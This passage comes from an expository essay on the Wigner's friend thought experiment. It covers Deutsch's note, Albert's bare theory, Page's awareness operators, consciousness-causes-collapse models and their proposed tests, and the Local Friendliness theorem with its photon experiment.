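| Is the friend conscious? (assuming a law) | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" | Yes |

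### Deutsch's message

In 1985, the British physicist David Deutsch made use of the second question. As Brukner describes the proposal, the friend passes a note out of the sealed laboratory that reads "I have observed a definite outcome" but does not give the outcome. Let μ be the state of that note. The friend writes the same note after either result, so by linearity the joint state is:

α(ψ1χ1μ) + β(ψ2χ2μ) = Φμ

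The note is the same in every term, so it factors out and leaves Φ intact. Wigner can read it, perform the joint test, and still expect +1. A note that revealed the result would be different in each term, and reading it would collapse the state. *Classical information and collapse in Wigner's friend setups* (2023) confirms this and also considers messages that reveal only part of the information. In *Relative Information, Relative Facts* (2025), Wigner checks for himself that the friend has finished measuring, so he knows that his friend knows the result, but he does not know what it is.

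*To the rescue of Copenhagen interpretation* (2018) objects that the friend's note carries no real information, because we already know that people who look at a measuring device see one result, whatever Wigner does afterwards. I agree that it carries no information about consciousness, although it looks like direct evidence that another person has had an experience, which a solipsist says nobody can have. Like the friend's claim to have known the answer before Wigner asked, the note would be the same if there were no fact about which result the friend saw, and a zombie would write it too. But Wigner does learn from it that the friend has finished measuring.

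Nor can anyone use Deutsch's note to recover the result after the joint test. *Emergence of Classicality in Wigner's Friend Scenarios* (2025) points out that the test makes the result inaccessible to both Wigner and the friend. In *The view from a Wigner bubble*, Cavalcanti (2020) imagines going further and reversing everything in the laboratory, so that the friend returns to the state she was in before she looked. If the note were outside the laboratory, Wigner would then have her signed statement that she had seen something definite, but she would not remember seeing anything or writing the note.

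### An observer with no particular belief

The American philosopher David Albert asked in his 1992 book *Quantum Mechanics and Experience* whether we might all be in the position of Deutsch's friend. He called the resulting view the "bare theory" because it adds no collapse, hidden particles, extra worlds or extra minds to the linear equations. It also keeps the usual rule that an observable has a definite value only if the state makes it certain that measuring it would give that value.

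Bub, Clifton and Monton (1998), in *The Bare Theory Has No Clothes*, describe an observer called Eve, who has measured an electron in a superposition of spin up and spin down. By the usual rule, it is not true that she believes "up", that she believes "down", that she believes both or that she believes neither. If her partner Adam asks which result she believes she got, she goes into a superposition of two answers. Adam therefore asks only whether she has some definite belief about the spin. She would say "yes" if she believed "up" or if she believed "down", so by linearity she also says "yes" in the superposition. She reports a definite belief, although there is no fact about which belief it is.

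Eve would come to the same conclusion if she put the question to herself, without Adam there. Albert shows similarly that she will think that repeating the measurement gave the same result, and that her colleagues agree with her about the result. In his words, she is "radically deceived even about what her own occurrent mental state is".

A few years earlier, Albert and Loewer (1989), in *Two No-Collapse Interpretations of Quantum Theory*, had used introspection to argue for the opposite conclusion. To the suggestion that a large system in a superposition is harmless because no feasible experiment can distinguish it from a mixture, they replied that a person who has read the pointer needs no experiment to tell the difference, "since he will know what he believes". On the bare theory, however, an observer in a superposition would also say that he knows what he believes.

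This deception goes further than any Descartes' demon could manage. Descartes thought that even if there was no fire, it was certain that he seemed to feel warm. If the bare theory is true, Eve can be sure that she seems to see one result and not the other, yet it is not true of either result that she seems to see it. Descartes' "I think" still holds for her, because she is thinking in both terms of the superposition, and by linearity this makes it definite that she is thinking. However, she can no longer be certain what she is thinking.

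The equations show only what Eve would report. To conclude that she *feels* sure of having a definite belief, we need a law connecting such reports, or the brain states behind them, with experience. Without such a law, the bare theory shows how a physical system could be wrong about its own beliefs, but it doesn't show that a conscious being could be wrong about how things seem to it.

### Objections to the bare theory

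Albert assumed that Eve answers correctly when her belief is definite, and deduced that she must answer incorrectly in a superposition. Bub and colleagues show that one can equally well start by assuming that she answers correctly in a superposition. Suppose she correctly answers "no" in two superpositions of "believes up" and "believes down", one with a plus sign between the terms and one with a minus sign. Adding the two gives "believes up", so by linearity she also answers "no" in that state, although her belief is now definite.

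They prove that no linear process makes her right every time. The states "believes up" and "believes up plus believes down" overlap, just as an arrow pointing east overlaps with one pointing north-east, but the answers "yes" and "no" do not. Unitary evolution preserves overlaps, so it cannot attach "yes" to one of these states and "no" to the other. This is the earlier result about C, applied to definiteness. No observable corresponds to "has a definite belief" in a sense that excludes superpositions.

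Albert can answer that we never find people with definite beliefs denying that they have them, so our brains must work the way he assumed. Bub and colleagues accept that he is free to say this. But this answer treats one set of brain states as special, which is just what defenders of the bare theory dislike about interpretations that add something to the equations.

Magnus (2004), in *The price of insisting that quantum mechanics is complete*, thinks that the difficulty is fatal. If Eve's "yes" means "I have a definite belief", she should withhold it when she has none. She can't, so her answer does not mean that, and the theory does not explain why we believe our beliefs are definite. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still means that the tank is full, even when it is empty, because gauges of that type usually work. Eve's "yes" can't get its meaning in this way, because on the bare theory nobody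 has ever had a working indicator of definite belief.

Bub and colleagues consider another objection decisive. After an experiment, I believe that I saw a particular result, such as a flash, and not merely that I saw something definite. The bare theory leaves Eve without any such belief, and asking herself which result she got only produces another superposition. In an example that the philosopher of physics Jeffrey Barrett suggested to them, Eve measures three electrons, the first certain to be up, the second certain to be down, and the third in a superposition. She will be convinced that the third result matched exactly one of the first two, but there will be no fact about which one she thinks it matched.

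Magnus is less impressed by this objection. If a child is afraid of a vampire outside the window, we only have to explain why the child believes in the vampire, not the vampire itself. Similarly, the bare theorist denies that I saw a flash in particular and explains why I think I saw something. I do not find the comparison convincing, because the child does believe in a vampire in particular. Treating my observation the same way would mean denying the flash but accepting that I believe I saw one, and the bare theory denies that belief too.

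The missing beliefs include the evidence for quantum mechanics. Barrett works out what a good measuring device would report if the linear equations always held. As the number of measurements grows without limit, the device approaches a state in which it would answer "yes" both when asked whether its results had the usual frequencies and when asked whether they were random. But real experiments are finite, and on this theory a physicist who reports spin up in 49 per cent of a run of trials is describing data that do not exist. Barrett calls such a theory empirically incoherent, because if it were true, we would not have the evidence that led us to accept it. Magnus allows that someone might go on believing the theory anyway, after discarding the evidence that led them to it.

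Albert himself raised a further problem. The explanation assumes that Eve definitely exists and can be asked. If the equations have held since the beginning of the universe, the universe's state now probably includes terms in which she was never born. She does not say "yes" in those terms, so it is no longer definite that she says "yes". There would not even be a fact about whether she exists. The cogito counts against the theory here, because when I think "I exist", I know that I do. A defender of the bare theory cannot reply that I only have the illusion of existing, since on this version there is no definite fact about whether I have the illusion.

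Bub and colleagues conclude that an interpretation without collapse should treat beliefs as always definite, even when the quantum state is a superposition of them. Albert and Loewer describe how the pilot-wave theory and their own "many minds" view achieve this by adding something to the equations. On either theory, Φ alone does not determine what the friend believes.

### Measuring oneself

Albert found that an observer who is also part of the system being measured has an unusual advantage. To adapt his set-up to Wigner's friend, suppose the friend has a notebook with two pages and writes the electron's vertical spin on the first. If the weights are equal, the electron and the first page are now in a superposition like Φ. The friend then performs the joint test on the electron and the first page, gets +1, and writes that on the second page. In both terms of the superposition, the friend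 can use the first page to predict the vertical spin correctly and the second to predict the result of the joint test correctly.

*The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* describes Albert's automaton as able to predict two incompatible quantities by measuring something about itself. No outsider could accurately predict both, because anyone who copied the spin into a notebook outside the laboratory would spoil the superposition and make the joint test unpredictable.

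This seems to give self-knowledge a special place in physics. However, *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) argues that we can predict and measure both values but cannot *know* both at once. In the notebook example, this may be because the friend has to read the first page to use it, which copies the spin into the friend's brain and spoils the prediction on the second page. The advantage also depends on where the records are rather than on consciousness, since a machine with two memory registers would have it too. By contrast, I know my toothache in a way that nobody else can, wherever they are.

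Thomas Breuer proved a limit on what observers can learn by measuring a system that includes them. Such observers must record what they find in their own state. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) states the theorem that if two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart. According to *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations*, the theorem also holds in classical physics. For example, a diary with room for only "wet" or "dry" cannot record whether it rained or snowed.

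To apply this to the friend, we have to decide what counts as the friend's own state. Breuer took it to be the state that gives the probabilities for all measurements on the observer alone. That state is the same for Φ as for the mixture, so the friend cannot discover by self-examination whether the joint state has collapsed.

*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* objects that Breuer's choice assumes observers perceive only what happens inside them, independently of their entanglement with other things. Breuer's theorem also compares averaged states, but in a single run of the mixture the friend's state is χ1 or χ2, neither of which is the average. If introspection reveals "flash" in a single run, it seems to reveal something that Φ does not contain. This argument again relies on Albert and Loewer's appeal to knowing what one believes, which a bare theorist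 rejects.

### Experiences that predict nothing

In *Consciousness and the Wigner's Friend Problem* (2004), the physicist d'Espagnat argues that a conscious friend creates a difficulty that a camera does not. He starts from the view that quantum mechanics only predicts what people will observe. On this view, he thinks decoherence is enough to deal with cameras and other instruments, because saying that a pointer is in a certain place only means that we would see it there if we looked, and no measurement we could make in practice will contradict that.

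The friend is different because, on this view, states of consciousness are the facts that the theory is about, and the friend's are as real as those of the physicist outside, whom d'Espagnat calls P. If both can use what they know to make quantum predictions, P can calculate the probability of a future result either by averaging the predictions of friends who have seen different results or by working directly from how P prepared the system. For some measurements on the friend together with the surroundings, the two answers differ, as they do for the joint test.

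Decoherence makes those measurements impossible in practice, but d'Espagnat does not think this solves the problem. He considers a theory inconsistent if it gives different answers depending on how one does the calculation, even if no one can check them.

His solution is that the friend has an "internal state of consciousness" that is real but private, and that P must ignore it when making predictions. He models this on the pilot-wave theory, in which each particle in the double-slit experiment goes through one slit while its wave goes through both. If the particle had a rudimentary mind and noticed which slit it went through, the pattern on the screen would be the same, as long as the particle could not tell anyone. Anyone who predicted the pattern from the particle's "knowledge" would get it wrong.

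With larger objects, decoherence washes out the interference pattern. Someone who took the object's private impression into account would then make no detectable error. For something as large as a person, private impressions are such a good guide that we treat them as public knowledge, which is why we can rely on a friend who says that the light flashed.

D'Espagnat offers two pictures of the world that would fit this. In one, bodies really exist and some of them have minds. In the other, science describes only experiences that people can share, and bodies are appearances. He argues that an appearance to my mind cannot produce your mind, so in the second picture minds come before matter and even before space and time.

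In either picture, the friend's experience is not an observable. Even if P knew everything that quantum mechanics predicts, those predictions would give P no evidence that the friend has an inner life. D'Espagnat argues by analogy that the friend has one, since the friend is surely as thoughtful as we are. He also grants that very simple systems might have private states. If such states don't affect any prediction, physics gives us no reason to attribute them to electrons or to deny them to friends.

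### Page's awareness operators

The physicist Don Page made the missing law part of the theory. Page (2011), in *Consciousness and the Quantum*, takes as basic the conscious perception, by which he means everything that someone is aware of at one moment. He assigns each possible perception p an "awareness operator" A(p), and proposes that

w(p) = ⟨A(p)⟩

where w(p) is the weight of the perception and ⟨A(p)⟩ is the expectation value, or average, of its operator in the quantum state of the universe. The weights of all perceptions add up to one. Every perception with a weight above zero really occurs, and its weight is the chance of getting it in a random draw from all perceptions. The weight makes no difference to how an experience feels. A toothache with a tiny weight hurts just as much.

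Suppose, for simplicity, that the operator for seeing a flash projects onto the friend's state χ1, and the operator for seeing none projects onto χ2. In Φ, the two perceptions have weights in the ratio |α|² to |β|². This agrees with *Mindless Sensationalism*, which shows that when the awareness operators are projectors, the measures equal the usual probabilities for the corresponding brain states. Both perceptions occur, as in the many-worlds interpretation, so the friend is not in suspended animation. Nor is the friend like Eve, because each perception has a particular content.

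The operators need not be projectors. *Typicality Derived* (2008) requires them only to be positive, which ensures that no weight is negative. This requirement alone does not rule out a large weight for some strange perception of flash and no flash at once. *Classicality of Consciousness in Quantum Darwinism* (2021) suggests that consciousness may occur mainly where the surroundings hold many copies of the same information, as the light in a room carries many copies of the information about where the furniture is. Most of the weight could then go to perceptions of an ordinary world. This suggestion is an assumption about the operators and does not follow from the quantum state.

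Page's theory does not make consciousness an observable in the sense Wigner would need. A physicist who measured the quantity that A(p) represents would learn a fact about somebody's brain, which would be evidence of experience only for someone who already accepted that A(p) was the right operator. On this theory, two beings in the same state cannot differ in experience, but that follows from how Page connects operators with perceptions, not from any discovery. He also regards perceptions as having no effects on the physical world, so they leave no further trace for an instrument to detect.

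He admits he does not know what the operators are. He compares detailed theories of when consciousness occurs to the cargo cults of the South Pacific, whose followers built airfields believing that planes full of goods would then land. But he claims that such theories are testable, because the weight a theory gives to the perception I am having now serves as that theory's likelihood.

A solipsist can use the same test. Suppose there are ten people, and compare a theory on which all ten brains produce perceptions of equal total weight with one on which only mine produces any. The weights have to add up to one, so the solipsistic theory gives my present perception ten times as much weight, and my having it counts ten to one in favour of solipsism. But there are ten such theories, one for each person who might be the only conscious one. If I initially give even odds to "everyone" and "only one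 person", and divide the probability of "only one person" equally among the ten candidates, the theory that only I am conscious starts with a tenth of the probability of the theory that everyone is. The two factors cancel, and the odds are still even. To favour the theory that everyone is conscious, I need a reason to prefer operators that treat similar brains alike before I consult my own experience, and no measurement can supply it.

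## Theories in which consciousness collapses the quantum state, and their tests

If Wigner was right that the linear equations fail for conscious beings, an outsider with full control of the laboratory could find out whether the friend is conscious without relying on the friend's reports. In the joint test with equal weights, a conscious friend would have collapsed the state by looking, and would give +1 only half the time. An unconscious friend (a zombie) would stay in the superposition Φ and give +1 every time, even if it described the flash in the same words as a conscious friend.

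### What else could spoil the test

The joint test detects interference, which distinguishes a superposition from a mixture. I can treat a loss of interference as a sign of a mind only if nothing else would have destroyed it. On theories of spontaneous localisation, for example, the test would also give +1 only half the time for a camera as large as the friend.

As controls, I could test a camera of the same size and temperature, and then the friend under anaesthetic, whose eyes might still respond to the flash. If interference disappeared only when the friend was awake, consciousness would be a strong candidate for the cause. But anaesthetics also change brain activity, so the cause might be some pattern of that activity that accompanies experience. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, imagine a "quantum zombie world" in which brain activity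 collapses quantum states and consciousness plays no part. They accept that no experiment could distinguish that world from one in which consciousness causes the collapse.

The most common way to lose interference is decoherence, which needs neither a mind nor a collapse. Suppose that one molecule of air bounces off the friend before the test. A friend who has seen a flash is sitting slightly differently from one who has not, so the molecule ends up in state ε1 in the first case and ε2 in the second. By linearity, the state is now:

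(ψ1χ1ε1 + ψ2χ2ε2)/√2

The joint test measures the friend and the electron but leaves out the molecule. The probability of +1 is then ½(1 + r), where r is the overlap between ε1 and ε2. If the molecule moves the same way in both cases, r is 1 and the test gives +1 every time. If the two states are as different as they can be, r is 0 and the probability is ½, as it would be for a mixture.

One molecule usually makes little difference, but the overlaps multiply. If each molecule has an overlap of 0.99, the combined overlap of a thousand is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the probability of +1 is 0.50002. A superobserver who included all the molecules in the test would again get +1 every time, but anyone who left them out would wrongly conclude that the state had collapsed.

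### Early objections

The philosophers Abner Shimony and Hilary Putnam criticized the idea that consciousness causes collapse in 1963 and 1964, respectively, according to Wikipedia's *Consciousness causes collapse*. French writes in *From a Lost History to a New Future* that most people have since abandoned the view.

Shimony took London and Bauer to allow a mind to be in a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen report that he argued that blurred vision and indecision are not examples of this, and they make a similar point about double vision. Someone with double vision says "I see it here and there", whereas someone in a superposition of seeing an object in one place and seeing it in another would name only one place, or would go into a superposition of the two answers.

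Wigner appealed to introspection. In a 1973 paper quoted by Primas and Esfeld, he wrote, "We ourselves never have felt we were in such superpositions". This is weak evidence, because the bare theory predicts that observers in a superposition would say the same.

Primas and Esfeld object that the idea that consciousness causes collapse conflicts with scientific practice. Geologists date rocks by radioactive nuclei that decayed long before anyone existed to observe them, and computers often store and process a measurement before a person sees it. A defender can reply that the rock stays in a superposition until somebody examines it, and then looks just as it would if the nuclei had decayed long ago. The evidence therefore does not refute the idea, but few geologists would accept that a rock has no definite history until someone examines it.

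### Why Wigner gave it up

Wigner's view of measurement varied from paper to paper. In a joint paper from the late 1950s, he held that a measurement is complete once a macroscopic object records the result. In his 1961 essay he gave consciousness a special role, but Mackintosh points out that in his well-known 1963 paper on measurement he left the problem unsolved and did not appeal to consciousness. In 1964 he wrote that collapse happens when a result enters "my consciousness, since I am the only observer". That comes very close to the solipsist position on Everett's list, although Wigner had rejected solipsism three years earlier.

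Wigner became increasingly uncomfortable with the solipsism in his early view. According to Wikipedia, he said in a 1982 lecture that this view deserved criticism as solipsism. The passages that Primas and Esfeld quote show a more gradual change. In 1973 he expressed a "desire for a less solipsistic theory". In 1977 he hoped for a deeper physics that would "not embrace solipsism, much truth as this may contain". In a paper published in 1983, he argued that anyone who wants to avoid "the solipsistic attitude" should not treat observation as a basic concept, and that physicists should try to describe observations too, including those of other people and animals.

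Decoherence gave Wigner a reason from physics to abandon the idea that consciousness collapses the quantum state. The German physicist H. Dieter Zeh published the first paper on decoherence in 1970, and recalls in *John Bell's Varying Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2014) that Wigner helped him publish it. Wigner took some time to draw the consequences for his own argument. Primas and Esfeld find his first doubts about treating large bodies as isolated in notes from 1978. According to Wikipedia, he wrote in 1984 that Zeh's work had changed his mind. Mackintosh notes that Leslie Ballentine, whose recollections appear in *A Meeting with Wigner* (2019), also confirms that Wigner publicly disavowed the idea.

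Decoherence undermines the first step of Wigner's argument, that the linear equations would put the friend and the electron in the state Φ. A friend who breathes, gives off heat and reflects light soon becomes entangled with the room, so Φ no longer correctly describes the friend and the electron.

Wigner seems to have recognised that this does not explain why the friend sees only one result, because in 1986 he still called collapse "both natural and necessary". By then he had concluded that quantum mechanics does not apply to the detailed behaviour of large bodies, such as a camera or the friend.

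### Sending a message by looking

Shimony later helped to test the idea. Hall, Kim, McElroy and Shimony's *Wave-packet reduction as a medium of communication* (1977) describes an experiment with a radioactive source and two scalers, which count and display decays. One observer tried to send a message by looking or not looking at the first scaler. A second observer watched the other scaler, which showed the same decays slightly later, and guessed whether the first observer had already seen each one. If looking collapses the state, the second observer might notice whether a decay was already definite.

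The second observer was right half the time, no better than guessing. The experimenters concluded that no message had got through and that this cast doubt on the idea that consciousness causes collapse.

The result counts only against the stronger claim that people can feel whether a state has already collapsed. If consciousness causes collapse, the first observer collapses the state by looking, and if the first observer doesn't look, the second observer collapses it. The second observer sees a decay with the same probability either way, because no measurement on one part of an entangled system reveals whether someone has measured the other part. Wigner's proposal therefore also predicts that the message will not get through.

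Another problem was that the delay was too short. Bierman (2003), in *Does Consciousness Collapse the Wave Function*, points out that it lasted only a few microseconds, whereas conscious experience of a stimulus seems to take about 300 to 500 milliseconds, so both people would have seen the decay before either was conscious of it. The experimenters acknowledged in a later comment that the delay should have been long enough for a person to notice.

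Bierman increased the delay to one second and recorded the second observer's brain activity instead of asking for a guess. After each decay, a computer decided at random whether to show the first observer a flash, and the second observer heard a beep one second later. Bierman compared the second observer's brain responses with and without the flash in the first 300 milliseconds after the beep, before the second observer's own consciousness could have caused a collapse. In usable recordings from 30 people, three of the ten peaks in the brain's response differed at the 5 per cent significance level. Bierman put the probability of getting such a result by chance at up to 1 in 50, and called for more research because "strong claims need strong evidence".

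I think the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The calculation treats the ten peaks as independent, but seven of them come from the same combined signal. Bierman also used a simpler test, which counts how many people showed a difference in each direction. Only two peaks pass that test at the 5 per cent level, and two or more out of ten would do so by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The rooms also had no acoustic or electromagnetic shielding. If the effect were real, people could use it to send messages in a way that quantum mechanics forbids.

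Richard James Lucido has since looked for a similar effect in reaction times. Participants classified numbers as odd or even after seeing a prime, a stimulus that can speed up or slow down the response to the next one. Radioactive decay determined the primes, and someone had looked at some of them beforehand. In two experiments in 2025, primes that a human had already seen affected reaction times more than unseen ones, but primes that only a cat had seen did not. Psi Encyclopedia's *Richard James Lucido* reports that each experiment had six participants. It also describes a 2024 replication in which unseen primes had a small effect too. Lucido suggested that accidental collapses or experimental error might explain this. If accidental collapses can explain an effect where the theory predicts none, the experiment is a poor test of it.

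### Does ordinary interference refute the idea?

In 2011, Yu and Nikolić argued that existing experiments had already refuted the idea that consciousness causes collapse. They relied on an experiment in which a laser shines through two slits onto a crystal, which produces pairs of photons. One photon of each pair, the signal, goes to a movable detector. The other, the idler, goes to one of two detectors that reveal which slit the pair came from. Yu and Nikolić reasoned that if only consciousness causes collapse, the signal photons should form an interference pattern as long as nobody is aware of where the idlers went. No such pattern appears, so they concluded that collapse had happened without consciousness.

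de Barros and Oas (2016), in *Can we Falsify the Consciousness-Causes-Collapse Hypothesis in Quantum Mechanics?*, find a mistake in this argument. The signal photons are entangled with the idlers, and this is enough to remove the pattern without any collapse, just as a molecule of air can remove interference from the joint test. To recover a pattern, experimenters must mix the idlers' paths so that the detectors no longer reveal the slit, and then sort the signal photons according to which detector their partners reached. One group forms bright bands proportional to cos²(βx), where x is the position of the signal detector and β depends on the apparatus. The other forms bands proportional to sin²(βx). Since cos²(βx) + sin²(βx) = 1, the bands disappear when we combine the groups, whether or not anyone is conscious of the results.

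De Barros and Oas then ask what a proper test would need. They imagine a cockroach trained to move its left antenna when a photon reaches its left eye and its right antenna when one reaches its right eye. Each movement makes a device send out a new photon from the corresponding side of a sealed box. If we send in a photon in a superposition of left and right, the photon that comes out should be in the same superposition if the cockroach is unconscious, and in a mixture if it is conscious.

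But anything left in the box that records which antenna moved also turns the output into a mixture. To prevent this, every part of the cockroach that the photon affected, perhaps 10²⁰ atoms, would have to return to its original state. Experimenters can limit such traces by cooling a system almost to absolute zero, but a cockroach at that temperature cannot move an antenna and is presumably not conscious. De Barros and Oas conclude that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable in practice.

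Their conclusion depends on the assumption that only warm, living creatures are conscious. If a cold quantum computer could be conscious, as some theories imply, heat would not rule out a test.

### A property that resists superposition

In *Quantum Mechanics and Experience*, Albert objected that Wigner had not said what "conscious" means. Without a precise definition, the proposal does not specify which systems collapse, so it is not yet a physical theory. Chalmers and McQueen try to supply such a definition. They do not endorse the resulting theory, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation.

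These theories differ on what collapses. The physicist Henry Stapp, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* describes as the idea's current champion, proposed that consciousness collapses whatever quantity a person is observing, but he needed a further process to determine which quantity that is. Chalmers and McQueen suggest instead that consciousness resists superposition. On their account, when a friend looks at a device measuring an electron in superposition, the superposition spreads from the electron to the device, the eye and the early stages of the brain's visual processing. When it reaches the brain states that correspond to experience, those states collapse, along with everything entangled with them.

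The simplest version of this theory forbids superpositions of consciousness altogether, but it runs into the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant measurement stops a system from changing. Picture a brain's state as an arrow that points east when its owner is asleep and north when awake. To wake up, the arrow has to turn through 90 degrees, and every position in between is a superposition. Suppose that the state collapses n times at equal intervals during the turn. After the first interval, the arrow has turned by 90°/n, so it collapses back to east with probability cos²(90°/n). The probability that this happens every time is:

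[cos²(90°/n)]ⁿ

This is 0 for one collapse at the end of the turn, about 0.78 for ten collapses and about 0.976 for a hundred, and it approaches 1 as the number of collapses increases. If superpositions of consciousness could not exist even for an instant, nobody would ever wake from a nap, and consciousness could never have begun in a universe without it.

### Letting consciousness collapse gradually

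Chalmers and McQueen's remedy is to allow superpositions of consciousness but make them unstable. They borrow the mathematics from the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared collapse to a betting game. Two gamblers start with $60 and $40, and pass a dollar back and forth on the toss of a coin until one has everything. The first wins 60 per cent of the time. In the same way, the squared weights of two states fluctuate until one reaches 1, and each state wins with the probability given by the Born rule. The general equation is:

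dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

The term with H gives the ordinary unitary evolution, and the other two produce the collapse. In these, λ sets the speed of collapse, dW is random noise, A is the operator for the property that resists superposition, and ⟨A⟩ is its average value. If the property already has a definite value, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero and the state evolves in the ordinary way. The further apart the superposed values are, the faster the state collapses. A brain that has just begun to wake up is in a superposition with very little weight on being awake, so the superposition collapses slowly enough for the brain to continue waking up.

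To define A, they need a mathematical theory of consciousness. They use integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, mainly because it is precise. Its quantity Φ (unrelated to the state Φ of Wigner's friend) measures how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts.

Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, develop a version in which integrated information resists superposition. Chalmers and McQueen object that seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one may involve the same amount of integrated information, in which case a superposition of the two experiences would never collapse. Okon and Sebastián reply that decoherence makes such cases extremely unlikely. Chalmers and McQueen prefer to use the theory's Q-shape, which represents the structure of an entire experience and so differs between green and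 blue.

The remedy gives up part of Wigner's motivation. He thought it absurd for a conscious being to be in a superposition, but on this theory most of us may be in small ones most of the time. Chalmers and McQueen prefer to say that there is something it is like to be in a superposition, but we cannot notice or report it. They admit that they do not know what it would be like, and consider this a significant drawback.

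### From two bits to a human being

Integrated information theory attributes a little consciousness even to a system of two on/off units that keep swapping states. The state with one unit on and one off has a different Q-shape from the state with both off, so a superposition of the two should disappear quickly if collapse is fast. Researchers could test this on a quantum computer. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) examines such minimal systems.

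An experiment in 2016 had already put two quantum bits into a superposition of swapping and not swapping, and the superposition survived. But the bits did not feed back into each other, so under integrated information theory they were probably not conscious. Chalmers and McQueen expect that quantum computers will eventually produce the kind of superposition needed for a test, and that it will also survive. That result would refute the combination of standard integrated information theory and fast collapse. A defender could still say that consciousness requires more integrated information, that collapse is slower, or that a different theory of consciousness is correct.

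In 2019, physicists observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. They could not have done so if every particle were conscious and its consciousness caused rapid collapse. The theory that consciousness causes collapse therefore fits better with the view that only fairly complex systems are conscious.

The most direct test, which Chalmers and McQueen call far-fetched, would look for interference in an isolated human being. They would take such interference as evidence that consciousness does not cause collapse. Simulating a brain on a quantum computer might be more feasible, but the simulation could leave out some biological feature that matters.

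That conclusion assumes that the person is conscious. If my neighbour gave +1 every time, a solipsist could keep the theory and conclude that my neighbour is a zombie. I could avoid the assumption by having someone perform the test on me. If I gave +1 every time, I would have good reason to reject the theory, because I know that I am conscious. If I gave +1 only half the time, and the experimenters had ruled out decoherence, I would know that something in me destroys interference. To use the test on my neighbour, I would still have to assume that this something accompanies experience in other people too.

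## Theorems that assume a friend's thoughts are as real as mine

Wigner's argument depended on the quantum state he assigned to his friend, which QBists do not interpret as a description of the laboratory. Newer arguments, which do not depend on how anyone describes the friend, place Wigner's sealed laboratory inside a type of experiment that the physicist John Bell devised in 1964. In these experiments, two people far apart measure particles from a common source and compare results. The newer arguments use what the friend saw as a premise, so physicists have had to state explicitly what Wigner took for granted about another person's mind.

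### Asking Charlie or undoing what he saw

The simplest version has three people. A source sends one particle of an entangled pair to Charlie, who is in a sealed laboratory, and the other to Bob, who is far away. Charlie always measures his particle's vertical spin. His result, c, is +1 for up and −1 for down. Alice stands outside the laboratory and is a superobserver. In each run she chooses at random between two options:

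- She asks Charlie what he saw and writes down his answer as her own result, A₁.
- She reverses everything that has happened in the laboratory since the particle arrived, which returns Charlie to the state he was in before he looked. She then measures the particle's horizontal spin herself and gets the result A₂.

Bob also chooses at random between two measurements on his particle, with results B₁ and B₂. Every result is +1 or −1. After many runs, Alice and Bob compare their results and calculate the average product for each pair of choices. The average ⟨A₁B₁⟩, for example, is 1 if the two results always agree, −1 if they always differ, and 0 if they agree half the time.

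When Alice reverses the measurement, she erases Charlie's memory and notes, so nobody can later find out what c was in that run. The question is whether there was ever a fact about what he saw.

### Why the sum cannot exceed 2

Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, make three assumptions, which they jointly call Local Friendliness:

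- Absoluteness of Observed Events: whatever someone observes is a single real event, and "not relative to anything or anyone".
- No-Superdeterminism: Alice's and Bob's free choices are uncorrelated with what happened before them, including what Charlie saw.
- Locality: Alice's choice does not affect the probabilities of Bob's results, or Bob's choice the probabilities of hers, even if we take into account what Charlie saw.

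Their version has two friends, but one is enough. Zeng, Labib and Russo (2024), in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers*, give a proof for a single friend. With the results relabelled, it concerns this sum:

S = ⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ + ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩

1. By Absoluteness, c has a value in every run, even if Alice later erases it. We can therefore consider separately the runs with c = +1 and the runs with c = −1.
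2. Within either group, A₁ = c, because Alice copies Charlie's answer.
3. By Locality, Bob's averages within a group are the same whether Alice asks or reverses. The sum for the group is therefore ⟨(c + A₂)B₁⟩ + ⟨(c − A₂)B₂⟩.
4. If A₂ equals c, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If A₂ differs from c, the first is zero and the second is +2 or −2. Since Bob's results are +1 or −1, the first average is at most twice the probability that A₂ equals c, and the second is at most twice the probability that it differs.
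5. By Locality again, these probabilities do not depend on Bob's choice. They add up to 1, so the sum for the group is at most 2.
6. By No-Superdeterminism, the proportion of runs in each group is the same whatever Alice and Bob choose. S is therefore an average of two numbers that are each at most 2.

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger S if the particles start in a suitable entangled state and Bob's two directions lie midway between vertical and horizontal. The first three averages are 1/√2 and the last is −1/√2, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) uses the same settings to prove Bell's theorem. With Charlie in the laboratory, the calculation also assumes that he and his equipment evolve unitarily, so that Alice's reversal restores the entanglement between his particle and Bob's.

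Bell derived a limit of the same form for an experiment without Charlie, and experiments have exceeded that limit many times. But Bell needed more than the assumptions above. In his 1964 proof, each particle carries a predetermined result for every measurement someone might make on it, including those nobody makes. Many physicists reject this, following Asher Peres's dictum that "unperformed experiments have no results". That objection does not apply to the theorem with Charlie, because he performs his measurement in every run and the proof gives A₂ no value in runs where Alice only asks him for his result.

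### A photon's path as the friend

Bong and colleagues carried out a version of the experiment using photons, with a friend on each side and three choices each for Alice and Bob. An optical device replaces Charlie's measurement by sending a photon along one of two paths according to its polarisation, the direction in which its light wave vibrates. The path represents Charlie. The experimenters "ask" him by sliding in a mirror that reveals which path the photon took. They reverse his measurement by leaving the mirror out and letting a second device merge the two paths.

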